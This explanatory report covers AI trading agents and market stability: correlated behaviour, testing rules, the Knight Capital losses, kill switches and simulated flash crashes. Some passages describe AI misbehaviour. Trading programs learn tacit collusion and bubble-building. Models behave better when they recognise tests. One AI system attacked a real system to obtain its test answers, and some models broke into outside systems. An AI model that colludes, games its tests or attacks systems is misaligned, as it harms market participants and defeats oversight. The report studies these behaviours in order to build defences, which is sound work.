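The figure of 2.0 is uncertain because it depends on h, which Kohli does not measure. The market shares are measured and r comes from an experiment with real models, but for h Kohli simply tries values from 0.2 to 0.9. At today's consumer concentration, changing h across that range moves N from about 1.5 to 12. The table also shows that personal differences between clients matter more than the number of providers. An agent with detailed information about its client's debts, plans and tax position might behave quite differently from another client's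 agent, even if both use the same model.

N can be estimated from the agents' trades, without guessing h. Subtracting each agent's average from its daily net purchases and dividing by its standard deviation makes every agent count equally. Adding the results across agents gives a daily total, S. The effective number, N, is n² divided by the average of S², where n is the number of agents. With 1,000 independent agents, S² averages about 1,000, so N is about 1,000. If they all move together, S² averages a million and N is 1. If S² averages 250,000, N is 4.

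This method requires only totals, so rival firms can contribute without revealing any client's trades. It doesn't require a price either, so hours of computing booked or software tasks created would work just as well as shares bought. But somebody has to collect the totals from all the firms involved, which is harder where agents have no central exchange. The method also misses harm that doesn't show in the count, such as a copied security flaw.

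An estimate of the number of independent agents could also be much too high if it comes from a calm period. In the 20 large US stocks that Kohli uses, the average correlation was 0.18 in calm markets and about 0.5 in turbulent ones. By the formula, those 20 stocks count as 4.5 independent stocks in calm markets and about 2 in turbulent ones. These figures are for stocks, but agents that react to the same falling prices could also become more correlated. For learning agents, the number can also change between crises, because one update by a provider changes many agents on the same day.

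### Evidence that language models behave alike

The value of 0.48 for r comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations, which differed in recent price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and how far the price was from fair value. Sensible traders should all buy something clearly underpriced, so the researchers first removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and fair value, then checked whether what remained was still similar across models.

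It was. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over a very large group of such models would reduce it only to 0.010, about 48% of the single-model figure. If the models had been independent, the variance of the average would have shrunk towards zero.

More capable models were more alike. Across all 21 pairs of models, a pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning explained 58% of the variation in correlation. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the similarity.

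That conclusion seems stronger than the data allow. The listed models come from four companies, two from each, so with seven models only about three of the 21 pairs could have shared a provider. Three pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the link with capability is less certain than it would be with 21 separate observations. The most capable model listed was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the study doesn't show whether the trend continues in stronger ones.

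Ross and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random between three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that shared architecture contributed to the agreement, which suggests that the choice of model matters somewhat. Goel and colleagues found that agreement rises with capability. In finance, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment, which Kohli uses as the higher value of r in the table. The lowest effective number comes from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were worth about 1.4 independent ones, according to Wang and Saxena's survey of this research. That implies an average correlation of nearly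 0.7.

Similar behaviour can help or harm a market. Ross and colleagues also put language models into a simulated market for a single asset, with traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed fair value more closely, because they all identified when the asset was underpriced. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, down from 100% with neutral comments.

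Each of these simulated markets contained only one family of models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have resisted the false comments better. A low effective number is not enough by itself to indicate a problem, because the same similarity made prices more accurate in one test and much less accurate in the other, depending on the information the agents shared.

### Whether a shared model is a risk that diversification cannot remove

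Two Federal Reserve economists, writing in their own names, argue that the shared model is the heart of the problem. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that adding more agents can't dilute a fault that affects all of them. Suppose unrelated mistakes cost each agent $1 a year on average, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a fault in the shared model that costs every agent $100. The expected loss is $2 per agent. Now take the worst 5% of years. With a huge number of agents, the unrelated mistakes average out to $1 each. But the fault occurs in one out of every five of those bad years, which adds $20, for an average loss of $21. In general, the average loss in the worst years is

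ordinary loss + (cost of the fault × its yearly probability) / share of years counted as worst,

provided the fault is rarer than the years counted. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. It assumes a shock that hits every agent, then shows that the shock doesn't average out. It doesn't establish how often real models have faults that would cause such a shock, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

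They also give a reason, unrelated to averaging, to vary models. Suppose each agent can pass a fault to ten others, and each transfer succeeds 15% of the time. One faulty agent then infects 1.5 others on average. As with loop gain, the fault can spread widely when this number is above 1, and in their model a large outbreak would reach about 58% of the agents. If agents used models different enough to cut the success rate to 8%, each faulty agent would infect 0.8 others on average and the outbreak would die out. Dividing the agents into five groups with no contact would limit an outbreak from a single source to about 12% of all agents, though an attacker could start one in every group.

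The economists' model also covers agents that copy one another. If each agent adjusts its behaviour by half the average change among its peers, an initial change eventually doubles, as it would with a loop gain of 0.5. Agents that copied each other more during a crisis would behave alike even if they ran on different models and had no fault in common.

### Kohli's simulation of synchronised selling

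Kohli disagrees about which shared element causes market-wide selling. In Kohli's simulation, thousands of agents manage clients' savings across 20 stocks, with price movements drawn from 33 years of real data. Every day the agents form views about the stocks and check their clients' risk. Half follow a volatility target, which cuts their holdings when prices become more erratic. Thirty per cent follow a drawdown rule, which halves a client's investments after a loss of more than 15%. Agents also review their choice of stocks more often after big market moves, because that is when clients open the app. Their combined orders move prices, which can trigger more selling.

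The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at a 5% share and 2.16% at 15%. Agents that checked daily and traded at once caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as an older kind of automated adviser that gave the same advice but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

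Concentrating the market in fewer model providers didn't increase these losses. An agent that downgrades a stock usually sells it to buy another, so the effects largely cancel across the market, much as they did in the first days of the 2007 episode. The risk rules, by contrast, require agents to sell everything at once. The remedies reflect this difference, and the table shows how much each one changes the main measure when agents manage 5% of the market.

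| Remedy | Change in worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| More personal advice (h raised from 0.4 to 0.8) | +6% |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on agents' share of trading | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, cap and different settings together | −63% |

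The cap applies once agents' orders pass 20% of normal daily volume and then holds them to 10%. By itself it was active on nearly 15% of days, often enough to be a nuisance, but together with the other two measures it was active on only 0.7%. The combination had no measurable cost to clients, whereas the random noise cost them as much as 2.26% a year because it caused so much pointless trading. When Kohli repeated the test under 14 different assumptions, the combination reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% every time.

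The best remedy depends on which rule the agents follow. When every agent followed a volatility target, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65%. When every agent followed a drawdown rule, varying the settings had no clear effect, but spreading the trades over five days cut the worst falls by 34%.

Having several providers did help when only one of them failed. Kohli fed false pessimism to the customers of a single provider for five days. The market fell by as much as 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. But when every provider received the false pessimism, the market fell by just over 1.2% whether or not one provider dominated, and the combined remedy roughly halved that fall.

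The simulation also shows that measures of similarity can be poor warnings of market-wide falls. Across 240 simulated economies with different settings, neither provider concentration nor the correlation between agents' trades helped predict later falls. An index based on the size of the agents' combined orders, the market's volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained 56% of the differences in those falls. Kohli tested the index only on economies generated by the model that inspired it, so it would probably do less well in a real market.

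### How far the results carry over

The 63% figure warrants caution because the simulated agents follow fixed rules and don't run on language models, and the share of the market they manage is an assumption. The simulation covers only large US companies and treats them as equal in size. Other investors appear only through a formula for how prices respond to orders, so nobody can step in early to buy, or sell ahead of the agents to profit from their predictable behaviour. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a 40% fall by 8.6 percentage points. The remedies reduced that to 2.5 points, but with only three runs the margin of error was as large as the estimate.

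The finding that views hardly matter for market-wide selling also depends on how much freedom the agents have. In Kohli's main setting, a change of view alters a client's portfolio only slightly. The models that Wang and Saxena tested sold a whole position in response to one fake headline. If the headline concerned the entire market, agents like these could cause a general sell-off even without a risk rule. Kohli's test with false information shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

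The results are weaker for crowding in individual stocks, the problem of 2007. Kohli writes that both model diversity and personal advice help against it. In the figures, personal advice reduced the movements of stocks relative to each other by 10–15%, but having ten equal providers reduced them by 1–5%, an effect barely distinguishable from zero.

The dispute with Nagaraj and Lee is therefore narrower than it seems. Both sides would reduce what agents have in common before a crisis, and Kohli's test of a single faulty provider supports limiting how many agents depend on one model. But if a regulator enforced such limits and ignored risk rules, agents would still sell together. A designer needs to list everything the agents share, including models, data feeds, instructions, thresholds and schedules, and work out what would happen if each one failed or triggered for all of them at once.

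This also applies where nothing has a price. Suppose several hundred firms' coding agents all install software updates at midnight. A faulty update would reach them all before anyone noticed, even if the agents ran on ten different models. Spreading the installations over a week would give people time to find the fault and withdraw the update, provided the first few did no lasting harm.

Without a central exchange, such differences are probably easiest to introduce through the defaults that access providers set. For instance, a broker could give each customer's agent a slightly different selling threshold. But agents that learn could undo this over time. If one threshold earned better returns, many agents might settle on it, as the quantitative funds settled on the same profitable patterns before 2007, so someone would have to keep measuring the agents' behaviour after the defaults were in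 place.

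## Testing agents before they connect and as they learn

Measuring agents can reveal a problem only after they have started work. Firms that trade by algorithm must also test their programs before connecting them to a market. The main EU rule on this is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The UK kept it after leaving the EU, and supervisors in both places still rely on it.

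### What finance requires of a trading program

A firm has to test a new program in an environment separate from its live trading systems. The tests should show that the program does nothing unintended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm also runs a conformance test with the exchange or broker, to check that the program reads market data correctly and that its orders interact with the exchange's matching system as intended. The conformance test is narrow, and a program that buys a thousand times too many shares could still pass it.

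A person chosen by senior management then authorises the release. Before the release, the firm sets limits on how many instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. Any later material change needs another review and new tests. Once a year the firm reviews all its programs and controls and writes a validation report, which senior management must approve.

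The yearly review includes a stress test at twice the heaviest message traffic and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. That margin may be too small where agent use is growing quickly. The number of agent accounts at Robinhood more than doubled between early July and late September 2026. If orders grew at the same rate, a system that passed the test in July could have exceeded its tested capacity by October.

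The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply these rules. The firms released programs slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Some tested programs against past periods of market stress and added new episodes soon after they happened. Other firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few scenarios, and some firms had not clearly written down what counts as a material change. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company to run the simulations. Most deployers of AI agents would be in a similar position, because they rent the underlying model.

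A test environment can also differ from the live system in ways that hide a serious fault. Knight Capital's losses came from old code on a single live server, and a test of the new software elsewhere could easily have missed it. Pilot trades and release limits give some protection against such mistakes because they apply to the live system.

### How learning strains the rules

RTS 6 requires a firm to record when each material change to a program was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The rule assumes that a person decides to make each change. But a purchasing agent might save a note about a problem with a supplier and avoid similar suppliers from then on. Its behaviour would have changed without any person making or approving the change.

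The latest EU guidance is the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding document from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor. It defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Read literally, that covers almost every update to a learning agent, including the note about the supplier. But when a firm retrains a machine-learning component or replaces a data feed, ESMA only considers it good practice to "consider retesting". It also wants supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in their yearly reviews.

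A firm that updates its agent every week runs 52 versions a year. If it validates the first one and decides that none of the updates is material, the other 51 run untested. Each decision might seem reasonable by itself. But if every update changed the agent's response in a random 1% of situations and no change were undone, the last version would respond differently from the validated one in 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%, of situations.

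ESMA warns firms about small recalibrations that add up in this way. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, takes the warning to mean that a series of small changes can together trigger the duty to retest. To apply that reading, a firm has to compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, because a comparison with the previous week's version would show only a 1% change every time.

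### Four ways to keep test results valid

The simplest option is to freeze the agent. The deployer fixes the model version, turns off training and clears the agent's memory after each task, so that the agent in use is the one that passed the test. The deployer loses whatever the agent would have learned, and has to start again when the provider retires the model. The test results still go out of date as other agents learn, though more slowly than if the agent were learning too, and some of those other agents might learn to exploit its fixed habits.

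Another option is to approve a range of changes in advance. US medical device regulation allows this through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for a purchasing agent might let it update its price forecasts but not add suppliers, raise its order sizes or gain new tools.

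An advance plan works best when the regulator can list the changes and check the results against known answers. Software that detects tumours can be tested on scans with known diagnoses, and tumours don't adapt to avoid detection. A trading agent's opponents do adapt, and its new strategies may need only the tools and order sizes that the plan already permits. The plan is therefore better at limiting which tools and order sizes an agent can use than at controlling how it uses them.

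A firm can also retest whenever enough of the agent's decisions have changed. It keeps a fixed set of, say, 1,000 situations and counts how often the new version's decision differs from that of the last fully tested version. With the 1% weekly changes above and a threshold of 5%, it would retest in the sixth week, or about eight times a year. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the firm first has to measure how often a single version's decisions vary. A simple count could also miss a rare but disastrous change. A different decision about a $10 purchase matters less than a new decision to spend the whole budget, so the firm should weight each difference by the possible loss.

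The remaining option is continuous shadow testing, in which a new version receives the same live information as the one in service but its orders are not sent to the market. The firm can compare the two for weeks on real situations that no test designer would have thought of. But the test can't show how the new version's orders would move prices or how others would react to them. The method is weaker still for negotiation, because once the shadow version writes something different from the agent in service, the other side's real replies no longer answer what it wrote, and the two can't be meaningfully compared.

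These options work better together. A deployer could keep the agent fixed between weekly releases and compare each release with the last fully tested version. If the difference is large, the deployer could repeat the full tests, then do shadow running and a small pilot. The agent would still learn, but in steps that somebody can inspect. This isn't possible for an agent that must remember what happened an hour ago to be useful, so its deployer has to rely more on limits outside the model.

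### What tests of single agents miss

All of these methods can be applied to one agent at a time, but an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently around other agents. In an invented example, two traders, A and B, know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Each share either of them buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Shares A and B buy | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
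|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $108 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 and 3 | $106 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 and 3 | $107 | $20 | $15 |

If the two traders compete, each buys four shares. Both would earn more if each bought three, but then either could gain $2 by secretly buying a fourth. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the other trader reacts to the resulting price of $107 by going back to four shares, because the cheat then earns $2 less in every later round than if both had kept buying three. Two traders who learn this can both keep to three shares without communicating. The price then ends up further from the true value, and whoever sells to them receives less. A tester who examined A alone would see it buy six shares for a profit of $36 and would have no reason to suspect anything.

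Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs can learn this kind of restraint. Goldstein (2026) explains the method in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. The researchers simulated a market with a market maker, investors who trade at random, long-term investors and informed speculators. The speculators were programs that used Q-learning, a basic form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every situation, and adjusts it after each trial. If the table values an action at $10, a new trial gives an estimate of $4, and new experience has a weight of 0.1, the entry becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4, or $9.40. The programs experiment a lot at first and less over time.

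The programs earned more than they would have under competition when random trading was either low or high, but not in between. With little random trading, they could infer each other's behaviour from the price and learned to punish aggressive buying, much as in the example. With a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for them to do this. A few unlucky losses lowered the table's values for aggressive trading, so the programs gave it up too soon. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both reduced liquidity and made prices less informative.

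*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises their follow-up study, in which the programs could plan ahead. This market also contained trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $105. The programs buy until trend-followers push the price to $110, then sell to the trend-followers, who lose up to $5 a share when the price returns to $105.

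The programs learned a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating, that overcame two problems that should in theory make such a scheme difficult to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who didn't cooperate. When trend-following was strong, the programs settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile. Agents that run on language models might also act as the trend-followers, since some of those in Wang and Saxena's experiments sold simply because prices were falling.

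It is unclear how often real agents would learn such strategies. The programs in these studies are much simpler than language models, and they trade in a simplified market. But the studies show that testing for forbidden messages or instructions would be inadequate, because the programs learned the strategies without either. A tester who runs a simulated market knows the true value of the asset, so they can calculate how much the agents would earn by competing and check whether they earn more. Doing this before release would be a change for some trading firms. The FCA found that some firms considered conduct risks, such as market abuse, more thoroughly when monitoring completed trades than during testing.

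### Project Logos

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. They are developing a shared simulation of a market in which language-model agents will manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the agents interpret information, allocate their money and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. They will also study how stress amplifies the agents' behaviour and test ways to influence it, according to a BIS project summary.

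The launch announcement contains no findings, and in late August the BIS still listed the project as ongoing. Its comparison of language models with rule-based managers could be its most useful feature. In Kohli's simulation, risk rules caused market-wide selling and the choice of model hardly mattered. If both kinds of manager in Logos sell together under the same constraints, that would support Kohli's conclusion. If only the language models do, the shared model is the more likely cause. Because Logos studies portfolio decisions, it will probably reveal more about crowding, as in 2007, than about a crash that happens within minutes.

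Breeden connects the project with earlier exercises at the Bank of England, in which financial firms responded to a crisis over several rounds as they learned what the others had done. She suggests also using the new simulations to test remedies, such as market-wide guardrails or agents whose objectives include public policy goals. A deployer can't easily run such a simulation alone, because it doesn't have its competitors' agents. An exchange, marketplace or regulator could run one with agents from several firms. It would need to erase what the agents learned during the test, since that could include how to collude.

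### Recognised tests and leaking tests

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents are more credible than experiments on people, because the agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory or a real market. A Q-learning program can't know this, because its table has no entry for being in a test. The assumption is much less safe for language models. Breeden points to evidence that some of them behave differently in testing than in real use.

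If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will be too good. Let f be how often the agent fails in ordinary use and q the share of tests it recognises. If it never fails a test it recognises, then

failure rate in testing = (1 − q) × f.

An agent that fails 2% of the time in ordinary use, but recognises 90% of its tests and passes all of those, would fail only 0.2% of its tests. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 2%. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building scenarios from real records, with ordinary names, untidy data and long stretches in which nothing happens. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a small live pilot. A large difference suggests that the test results are unreliable, though the cause might be unrealistic tests rather than recognition.

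The opposite mistake is also dangerous. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic described tests in which its models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe an AI system that carried out a real attack to obtain the answers to its test. Danielsson attributes its autonomy to the whole deployed system, including the model's access to tools, data and permissions. Testing a model without its tools would therefore miss much of the danger.

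Software outside the model has to block the network, and the test accounts should hold play money and passwords that work nowhere else, because testers can't rely on telling the agent that nothing is real. An environment with no outside connections is safer but inevitably easier for the agent to recognise as a test. It therefore makes sense to run the dangerous tests there first, then use shadow running and tiny live transactions to check whether the agent behaves the same way outside.

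### A test plan for one agent

In this example, an agent spends up to $5,000 a day on the computing marketplace described earlier and receives an update every week. The numbers below are illustrative, and deployers would need to choose their own.

| Stage | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and stored memory | Something can change without the deployer finding out |
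| Isolation | Tries to reach the internet and real accounts from inside the test environment | Any attempt succeeds |
| Conformance | Sends rejected orders, duplicate confirmations and out-of-date prices | The agent pays twice or resends an order endlessly |
| Scenarios | Runs 3,000 cases, many of them from real records and past shortages | The agent exceeds its budget or buys time it doesn't need |
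| Load | Doubles the heaviest traffic of the past six months, or goes higher if use is growing fast | Orders go missing or spending limits stop working |
| Group | Lets 200 copies learn alongside other agents, then cuts the supply of machine time | Loop gain exceeds 0.5, or prices settle far from the competitive level |
| Shadow and pilot | Runs the agent in shadow for two weeks, then lets it spend $50 a day | The agent behaves differently than it did in testing |
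| After release | Compares every weekly version with the fully tested one | Decisions differ in more than 5% of cases, so the agent needs a full retest |

The group stage is the hardest to do well. The tester can measure loop gain by removing some supply and counting the extra hours that agents book early, but the result applies only to the mixture of agents in the test. A test with two hundred copies of one agent shows how that agent reacts to itself, but competitors' agents could make the loop stronger or weaker. The tester should repeat the test with different mixtures, including some with agents that follow price trends.

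If the agent passes, the tester could certify that a particular version, with the listed tools and permissions, completed 3,000 scenarios without exceeding its budget. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 cases would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. The tester could state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in situations like those tested, provided the agent didn't behave better because it recognised the tests. An agent that makes 1,000 purchases a week could still fail almost once a week.

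The certificate should also state the loop gain, describe the agents in the group test, and set an expiry date and the amount of drift that would void it sooner. The tester couldn't honestly certify that the agent is safe in general, or that it will never learn to collude with agents it hasn't met. The marketplace could check the certificate whenever the agent connects and refuse any version the certificate doesn't cover. This works only if the model provider discloses every update and the deployer reports changes to the agent's memory.

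## Setting limits the model cannot override and stopping a single agent

An agent that has passed its tests will still make mistakes, and testing does little to limit the damage from each one. Limiting the damage takes hard limits outside the model and a kill switch that stops one agent or all the agents of one deployer. Knight Capital had several limits in August 2012, but none could stop its faulty program.

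### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC, the US securities regulator, set out what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

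The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. A counter used to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on.

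In late July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

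In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the old code turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there too.

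When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Together, these positions were more than 3,300 times the account's $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault. Other traders also paid or received the wrong prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

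Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of connecting to a market.

### What could have stopped the losses sooner

A second technician might have spotted the missing code, but that would have prevented only this fault. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to produce real quotes. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

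A more general safeguard would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check would not have required anyone to know that Power Peg existed. On average, each customer order led to nearly 19,000 trades. If the router had been unable to send more than 100 small orders for each customer order, the 212 customer orders could have produced at most 21,200 small ones instead of millions.

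This check has to come at the last point before an order leaves the firm. Knight had controls against wrong orders in the systems that fed the router, but the fault was in the router. The check also has to block orders automatically and count unfilled orders toward the limit. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored them. Under such a limit, a trader who can hold $1 million of shares and already has $900,000 could send ten more orders of $100,000 each, because none of them counts until it is filled.

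A kill switch serves a different purpose, since someone may need to use it before anyone understands the problem. Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was losing money. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down when they passed a loss limit.

### The kill function in European rules

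The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it would have to stop everything to stop one faulty program.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the rule, allows a firm to use several switches and procedures instead of one kill switch. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any group of them, at once.

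Cancelling orders doesn't stop a program from sending new ones, and it doesn't undo trades. At Knight, millions of orders had already traded. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the program and managing any remaining orders and positions. The shutdown must not disrupt the market, and firms must test these arrangements every year.

The same regulation requires hard limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages sent to an exchange. Orders count towards the limits as soon as the firm sends them. The system must also switch off after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight would probably have lost far less if it had met these requirements.

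Brokers that give clients direct access to an exchange must apply their own limits to every client order, even if the client has limits too. Only the broker may change its limits. This is a useful precedent for AI agents because the person or program sending the orders cannot change the limits on them.

Many AI trading systems have nothing comparable. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents built on language models, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven had published code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. In one popular system, TradingAgents, the stop-loss is only a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. Some of the code also contained safety features that never ran, a problem similar to Knight's. These are research prototypes that can't place orders by themselves,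 and a broker's limits would still apply to anyone who connected one to a real account.

### How three language models reacted to false news

Wang and Saxena then measured how much harm the missing safeguards might cause. They began by collecting trading decisions from three language models: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each model managed 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the stock, its price change over the past five minutes (from a 6% fall to a 6% rise), and whether the position was new or already 3% below its purchase price. Half the cases included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered all 108 cases three times.

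The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that moved real markets: a fake Emulex press release (2000), a false Associated Press tweet (2013), a tweet impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly (2022), and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023). The 2013 tweet briefly erased $136 billion of market value. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False news | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
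|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, without the president's name | At most 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | At most 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the invented investigation, they sold all or nearly all of the position. Luna was much more careful about the tweet and the Pentagon report, usually replying that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, perhaps because a press release looks more official than a tweet.

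Gemini's response to the 2013 tweet depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. With his name included, as in the original, Gemini sold 28% of the time, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time. It had apparently recognised a famous event from its training data and not judged whether the claim was plausible. Testing a model only on well-known hoaxes could therefore make it seem far more sceptical than it is.

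Without any news, the models behaved quite differently from each other. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

### The simulated market

The next step was to put many such agents in one market. The simulation covers an hour of trading, second by second, in a single asset with a true value of $100. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, with a little random movement added. Value traders buy when the price is too low. For every dollar the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second. If someone sells steadily, the price falls until the value traders are buying as fast as the seller is selling, so

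fall in price, in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80.

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 shares a second, which gives a fall of $2.50. The simulation produced a 2.6% fall. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes gives a fall of about $9.20, and the simulation produced a 9.2% fall, roughly the size of the 2010 crash.

Each AI agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, because TradingAgents took at least that long to reach a decision when Wang and Saxena timed it. The agents don't all decide at the same moment. They buy or sell as often as the real models did in similar conditions, and when an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

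With no agents in the market, the fake SEC investigation lowered the price by only 0.1%. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results.

When one seller spread 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell by just 2.6%. Four hundred agents holding the same total sold their shares within about four minutes, and the price fell 9.6% on average. By the formula, that pace of selling accounts for a fall of nearly $6. The rest probably comes from orders arriving in blocks of 300 shares while liquidity is falling. When the researchers held liquidity constant, 200 agents never caused a flash crash.

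The agents also made other shocks worse. In the 2010-sized crash, 400 agents copying DeepSeek's decisions sold as the price fell and their positions lost money, which deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. With 800 agents, the fall reached 23.7%. When 400 agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, it reached 35.9%. Luna agents had no effect on this crash because Luna didn't trade on price movements alone.

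### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that the published designs lacked. An order freeze blocks an agent's new orders without waiting for the model to reason. In the simulation, it lasted ten minutes and began when the price fell within one minute by more than three times the standard deviation of one-minute changes in calm conditions. Hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position, or about $900. A source check made agents ignore a headline until a second source confirmed it. They also tested the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The table gives the average lowest point with 400 DeepSeek agents.

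| Safeguard | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
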